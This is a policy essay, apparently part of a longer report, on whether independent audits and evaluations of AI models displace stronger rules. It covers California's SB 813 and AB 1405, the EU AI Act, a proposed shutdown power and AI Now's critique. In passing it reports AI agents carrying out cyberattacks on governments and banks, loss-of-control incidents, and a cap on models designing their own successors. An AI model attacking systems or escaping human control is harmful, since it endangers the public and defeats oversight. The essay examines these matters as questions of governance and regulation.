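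Still, evaluators such as SecureBio get little time, which makes it unlikely that a release will be stopped whatever they find. A release date that the developer has already promised to customers has the same effect. Evaluators could make the record more informative without weakening secrecy by stating before they begin what result would lead them to advise against release. Readers would then know, for each model, whether the evaluator had given that advice and whether the developer had followed it.

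### Laws with penalties attached

Legislators have begun to make outside evaluation mandatory. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers, backed by penalties. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary.

New York's experience suggests that one likely weakness of such a law is its standard. If auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, the developer can do what Anthropic did and change the framework before the next audit, and the auditor will truthfully report compliance. A legislature could prevent this by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, although there is no agreement yet on what that minimum should be for dangerous capabilities.

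Developers release new models several times a year, so an annual audit will often examine a model that has been on sale for months. The audit is therefore better suited to checking whether the company does what it says, such as running the promised tests and recording the results, than to stopping a particular release. These checks are useful because a false statement about safeguards may be easier to penalize than a dangerous model, since the auditor can compare the statement with the company's files.

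The European Union has set up its penalties first and left more of the auditing voluntary. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but does not itself require outside evaluators. A 2025 code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions, broadly, when the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

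The developer makes the first judgement on both exceptions, as New York employers do when they decide whether their software is covered. But the European Commission should at least know which developers to ask, because the Act presumes that a model is covered if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses that line. A count of operations does not depend on how the company describes its internal procedures. Guha and colleagues' worry about developers who combine several smaller models still applies, but evading the rule that way requires engineering work, while a New York employer can evade its rule by having a lawyer describe its procedures differently.

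The penalties are larger too. The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, roughly a thousand times the most that Wright and colleagues thought a New York employer could face in a year. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which no auditor of Facebook or pymetrics could do.

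Whether any of this changes behaviour depends on the Commission's willingness and ability to investigate. New York's department could fine employers every day, and the Comptroller still judged its enforcement ineffective. The Commission's power to fine these developers began only in August 2026, so by the end of the year it had little enforcement record to judge. Unlike New York's department, it can evaluate a model itself under the Act or appoint independent experts to do so, and a developer that refuses them access risks a fine. These evaluators would not depend on the developer for access or future invitations.

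## Whether audits take the place of stronger rules

An honest audit backed by a penalty can still do harm if lawmakers choose it over a better remedy. Suppose a city is about to ban facial recognition in its schools. The vendor offers a yearly outside audit instead, the council agrees, and every year the auditor correctly reports that the cameras recognise pupils of all races equally well. The pupils are still under surveillance, partly because the council accepted the audit in place of the ban.

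Audit-washing requires a weak audit, but in this example a strong audit does more damage than a weak one because a council member can defend it more easily. The criticism rests on the political claim that lawmakers who get audits tend not to go on to pass stronger rules, so better payment, scope, access and publication would not answer it.

### The case in *Moving Beyond Audits*

The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) makes this criticism most fully. It discusses audits together with impact assessments, in which a company describes a system's likely effects, and laws that give researchers access to company data. Policymakers were making these three tools their main response to the harms of AI, and the institute thought all three had the same defects.

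All three are procedural: they require a company to inspect, document or disclose something, whereas a bright-line rule prohibits a practice. A company can treat the procedure as a business cost and continue the practice. Under New York's hiring law, for example, an employer with a very poor impact ratio complies by posting it.

AI Now also objected to industry's role in designing the tools. Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and IBM had all publicised their own auditing tools or templates. At a congressional hearing in September 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called prescriptive regulation premature and said his group supported voluntary frameworks like the one from NIST. Companies can also abandon voluntary measures. Twitter cut its ethics team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

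Relying on audits can also leave outsiders to find the harm. A law that gives researchers access to data assumes that enough of them have the time, money and skill to use it, and it leaves the company in control of that access. In August 2021, for example, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Inviting affected communities to help with audits may not solve the problem. AI Now feared that it would demand more work from the people already harmed while lending the company legitimacy.

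Lastly, an audit usually starts after someone has decided to build the system, so it seldom asks whether anyone should have. AI Now's examples of regulators' inspections show the difference. Clearview AI's own panel had asked how often its search engine found the right face. The British privacy regulator investigated the company under data-protection law, and in 2022 fined it more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British data. No accuracy test could have led to that order. (Clearview went on to contest it in the British tribunals, so enforcement was not quick either.)

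AI Now saw value in some kinds of audit. It credited audits by journalists and independent researchers with spurring campaigns against harmful systems, and it wanted legal protection for the people who do them. It was more hopeful about audits of how a company makes decisions than about audits of its code.

Its evidence is mostly a survey of bills, company announcements and research papers. These show that audits were popular with companies and officials, but they include no example of a legislature giving up a stronger rule because it had settled for audits. Crenshaw's testimony comes closest, because he offered a voluntary scheme as the alternative to binding rules, but as a lobbyist he would presumably have opposed binding rules anyway.

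### Older versions of the argument

One of the two earlier works AI Now drew on is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. From the early 1980s, audits of medicine, teaching and the environment multiplied in Britain and North America, which Power traced to political demands for accountability. Auditors can't redo a hospital's work, so they check whether the hospital has a system for checking itself. The hospital then arranges its work to produce records that auditors can check, whether or not patients benefit. The Google privacy assessments, which verified that a privacy programme existed, fit his account closely.

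Power has since softened his view. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he wrote that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting and may be value-enhancing". In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he acknowledged that he had taken more than two decades to answer critics who asked what mechanism sustains the effects he described. Even if he is right about what auditing does to organisations, it doesn't follow that a legislature would pass stricter laws if it couldn't rely on audits.

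The other work, Gansky and McDonald's *CounterFAccTual* (2022), attacked the leading academic conference on algorithmic fairness. Its main target was documentation, such as "nutrition labels" for datasets and models. Advocates of documentation hoped that writing the labels would make engineers more careful, that buyers would choose better products, and that injured people could use the labels in court. Gansky and McDonald replied that engineers answer to a business, that documentation gets lost as software passes from firm to firm, and that people seldom know which system harmed them.

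They compared a model to an N95 face mask. A certificate shows how the mask performs in a test. A hospital buying masks in 2022 needed to check far more than a hobby carpenter did in 2019, and the manufacturer could not decide how much checking was enough for both. In the same way, they argued, facts about how engineers made a system do not predict whether it will be fair in use.

AI Now quoted their complaint that reformers never get to ask "even if a system executed its task perfectly, would it be just?" The original passage is about people who treat the laboratory as the place where ethics happens. The complaint would mostly not apply to ProPublica's study of the reoffending score, because the journalists examined a system that courts were already using. It would apply to a frontier evaluation before release, which happens in the laboratory on a model the developer has already decided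 to make. The passage therefore fits the testing of frontier models better than it fits some of the audits AI Now was writing about.

It also creates a difficulty for AI Now, which cited Gansky and McDonald. They thought the courts and agencies that should protect people were captured, hollowed out or never designed for the job, and the same courts and agencies would have to enforce a ban. AI Now wanted agencies to use existing law at once, so it had to be more hopeful about them than Gansky and McDonald were.

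Some researchers do assess whether a system should exist. In *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, Broussard (2023) describes *Cameras in the Classroom*, a University of Michigan study of facial recognition in schools. The researchers concluded that the technology was unsuited to school security and would make surveillance seem normal, and they called for a ban. They could consider whether the system should exist because no vendor had hired them to answer a narrower question.

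### California's two audit laws

Audits kept gaining support after 2023. By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted to make them mandatory, according to a CalMatters story that LAist carried. California is a useful test of AI Now's claim because it passed audit laws and considered much stronger measures within the same few months.

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, by Jerry McNerney, and Assembly Bill 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditor, the "independent verification organisation". A state agency has until January 2028 to publish the criteria, which must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. The company may pay its verifier the market rate, but not an amount that depends on the result.

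The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not require developers to hire one of these verifiers, or undergo any audit, before releasing a model. It also disclaims any state endorsement of a model. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced a "landmark" bill "to assess artificial intelligence safety risks", but the law provides for verifiers who could assess those risks if a developer asked them to.

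The enacted law does not make a developer that passes an audit immune from lawsuits, which would be the plainest way for an audit to displace a stronger rule. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury may hear about the audit and still find against the developer, though it may also be impressed, as the court in *United States v. Anderson* was by a laboratory's compliance with DNA standards. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable either.

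The bill became less ambitious in one respect. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, described a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the final law gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. The analysis names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source.

AB 1405 regulates auditors. From January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public registry, and anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general. According to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. In the final digest, the bill bars them from seeking or accepting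 such a job only while the audit is under way, and it also includes a general ban on conflicts of interest.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. The registration requirement therefore applies to auditors who check a company's own controls, which is a clear example of what Power describes. Such audits may still be worth having, since a company with no controls is unlikely to be safe, but a model can be dangerous even when its developer's controls are in order.

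The Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, supported the laws, calling the two bills a "thoughtful and durable framework". Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, wanted more than an optional scheme. A week after Newsom signed the laws, Forbes quoted her calling for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job" (the article is listed in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*). She was speaking about federal inaction and the industry's calls for a slowdown, but her objection also applies to optional audits, because they need the industry's permission.

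### What the governor's experts recommended

On 18 September, nine days after signing, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and set a date of December 2027 for most of the work on the registry. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reported that the order also called for advice by 16 November on whether to require on-site auditors at frontier laboratories and an independently tested "kill switch".

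The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went much further than the law. The agency that wrote it consulted four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) describe the main proposals.

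| Question | SB 813 as enacted | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an outside evaluation? | No | Yes, during training, development and deployment |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer | State officials, as an option to consider |
| What does the state receive? | A yearly report on the verifier's methods and funding | The verifier's unredacted findings |
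| What can follow a bad result? | A court may weigh the audit if someone sues | The state may order an immediate shutdown |

The experts also wanted the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) quotes the plan's principle that "the state, not companies themselves," should set the baseline.

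This looks like the opposite of audits displacing stronger rules. Ten weeks after signing SB 813, which set up an optional scheme, the governor was promoting a compulsory one with a shutdown power. But the compulsory scheme was not law, and SB 813 probably did not prompt it. AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies that year, and lawmakers might have wanted shutdown powers sooner without an audit scheme to build on.

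The reactions divided in a way that AI Now might have predicted. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", powers that could stop a company. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, instead welcomed progress on issues like the independent evaluation of models. One sentence from each is thin evidence, and Cuéllar did not oppose the powers Becerra named.

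The recommendations also raise a second concern, that work on some harms could displace work on others. The report covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines by events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. It leaves out discrimination, job loss and children's safety. Its co-authors replied that once California has credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk, it will be easier to test for other harms. That may be true of the paperwork and the independence rules, but knowing how to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack does not qualify someone to judge a hiring tool.

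California had also acted on the other harms, though. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that by the time of the September order, the state had imposed a five-year ban on toys containing AI companion chatbots and required safeguards for chatbots that children use. The toy ban is the kind of bright-line rule that AI Now says audits push aside.

### The case of liability in 2025

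The best evidence that audits took the place of stronger rules in California comes from the year before. In June 2025 an earlier expert panel, also convened by Newsom, concluded that the AI industry needed evaluation by independent outsiders. Its report said nothing substantial about liability, the rules on when an AI company must pay for the harm it causes. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) argued that this omission, and the report's release more than halfway through the legislative year, would probably stall serious liability bills until at least 2026. The article blamed Newsom for stifling them, "intentionally or not".

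This fits the pattern AI Now described, because the experts recommended evaluation, left out a stronger remedy, and California passed an evaluation law the next year. But the article is an opinion piece that predicted a delay. It did not show that legislators would otherwise have passed the liability bills, which had strong opponents. California also still had legal recourse despite the gap. In the same week as the November recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

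### The White House Accord

The federal version is much weaker. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for the companies to use outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Newsom said in November that Trump's approach allowed "the fox to guard the henhouse", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He is widely expected to run for president, which gave him a political reason to draw the contrast.

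The accord fits Kak's worry better than the California laws do, because it depends on the companies' consent at every stage. It would displace stronger rules if Congress or the president gave it as the reason not to legislate. That is hard to establish while Trump opposes binding rules for other reasons. He rejected guardrails on AI in mid-September, before the accord existed. The accord can't take the place of a law he already didn't want, although it can make refusing one look more respectable.

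### The burden of proof

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction make a similar complaint about evaluations. Under a policy built on testing, they argue, a developer may go ahead unless somebody finds a dangerous ability. They want developers to have to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. The two policies lead to opposite decisions when testing is difficult. For example, if an evaluator has four days and finds nothing, the developer could release the model under the first policy but not the second.

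In *Zero Trust AI Governance*, AI Now and its partners also wanted to put the burden of proof on companies, so they can sound like the people worried about extinction, but their reasons differ. Those people mostly doubt that the test is reliable, for reasons *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had already listed, and they fear that a mistake might leave nobody alive to correct it or sue over it. AI Now doubts that the test measures the right thing. It is concerned with people whom automated systems already harm, and lawsuits, fines and deletion orders are useful to them.

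If an evaluator could prove that a model would never deceive anyone or help with a weapon, most of the extinction objection to releasing it would disappear. AI Now would still want to know who owned the model, whom it put out of work, and whether an employer should use it to sort job applicants.

California's November plan would shift only part of the burden of proof to developers. Large developers would have to undergo testing, which they can now avoid. But to halt a model, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. As reported, the plan would license auditors but not models. Its cap on recursive self-improvement comes closer to what those who warn of extinction want, because the state could limit a line of development without proving that a particular model was dangerous.

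### What binding rules need from audits

Defenders of audits can reasonably reply that strong rules depend on the knowledge audits produce. A legislature can't set a limit on something nobody has measured. In facial recognition, the audits came before the bills, the halts in sales to police and the proposed bans. The German Marshall Fund paper that popularised the term "audit-washing" still welcomed the spread of algorithmic audits, because they could increase transparency while leaving room for innovation. Data & Society, the research institute that had published the red-teaming brief, set out both the limits of audits and the regulation they would need around them in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023).

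Frontier AI offers a recent example. After the Hugging Face hack, outside investigators explained how OpenAI's agents had behaved, and in a September order Newsom asked experts whether companies should have to report loss-of-control incidents of that kind. The attack was no doubt the main reason for the order, but officials can better decide what companies must report if someone has worked out what happened.

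The argument from expertise holds only if the expertise reaches the state. Evaluators who work under confidentiality agreements may learn much that no official ever reads, and under SB 813 the state will receive descriptions of their methods but not their findings. The November proposal for unredacted findings would close that gap. SB 813 also requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to help identify the standards. The engineers' knowledge is hard to replace, but companies that help write an early standard can influence what later lawmakers regard as normal.

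A second reply is that bans and licences need testing too. Licences clearly do, since the drug regulator that AI Now and its partners admired needs trial results to decide whether to refuse a drug. So do limits on what a model can do, or on how its maker builds it. To enforce a cap on recursive self-improvement, California would have to know how much of a developer's research its own models were doing. The experts therefore wanted developers to disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, and somebody would have to check the figures.

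Bans on a use need much less measurement. An inspector can tell whether a toy contains a chatbot without measuring how well it talks, and a city can ban facial recognition in schools without knowing its error rate. Much of what AI Now wanted to ban is of this kind. So the reply is a strong objection to licensing frontier models but a weak one to banning particular products.

The last reply is about what legislatures will pass. AI Now conceded that procedural tools are less controversial for industry and so more feasible. Defenders see this as a reason to start with them, and critics see it as a sign that the tools place little burden on companies. Both may be right about a given law. SB 813 places no burden on developers, which probably helped it pass, and its passage gave Newsom something to speed up nine days later.

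### Displacement or sequence

Defenders say audits come before stronger rules, while critics say audits replace them. These outcomes look the same at first, because either way the legislature has required audits without banning anything. The defenders' claim can't be refuted unless it includes a deadline for the stronger rules. By 2026 New York City had enforced its hiring-audit law for three years without setting a pass mark, which gives the defenders little support. But this doesn't prove that audits replaced stronger rules, because nobody has shown that the city would otherwise have banned the software.

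Records of why a stronger bill failed would be better evidence. If audits displaced stronger rules, there would be signs such as lobbyists citing the audit scheme against a bill, committee analyses repeating the argument, and legislators giving it as their reason for changing their votes. Commissioner Ohlhausen's dissent in the LifeLock case is a similar sign, since she cited an assessor's approval as a reason not to bring a case. She was outvoted, so the assessment did not displace enforcement even there.

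Comparing states that have audit laws with states that don't could mislead, because some legislatures may regulate more than others. California, for example, has passed more AI laws than any other state. Even if states with audit laws also had more bans, audits could still have prevented a ban or two in each of them. A fairer comparison would follow states that were equally active in regulating AI before one of them adopted audits.

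The lawsuits that SB 813 anticipates will eventually provide evidence that is easier to count. If injured people and prosecutors use audit reports to show what a developer knew, audits will be strengthening liability. If developers' lawyers introduce most of the reports, and those developers win more often than similar developers without reports, the words "not conclusive" will have protected plaintiffs less than legislators intended.

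The earlier test will come in 2027, when California's legislature considers the November recommendations. If it passes both compulsory testing and the shutdown power, the optional law of 2026 will look like a first step. If it passes only the testing, the reason will matter. Legislators might reject shutdown orders solely because they raise legal and practical problems that testing does not. The defenders' case would suffer much more if developers supported the testing provisions and then told legislators that testing made the shutdown power unnecessary.
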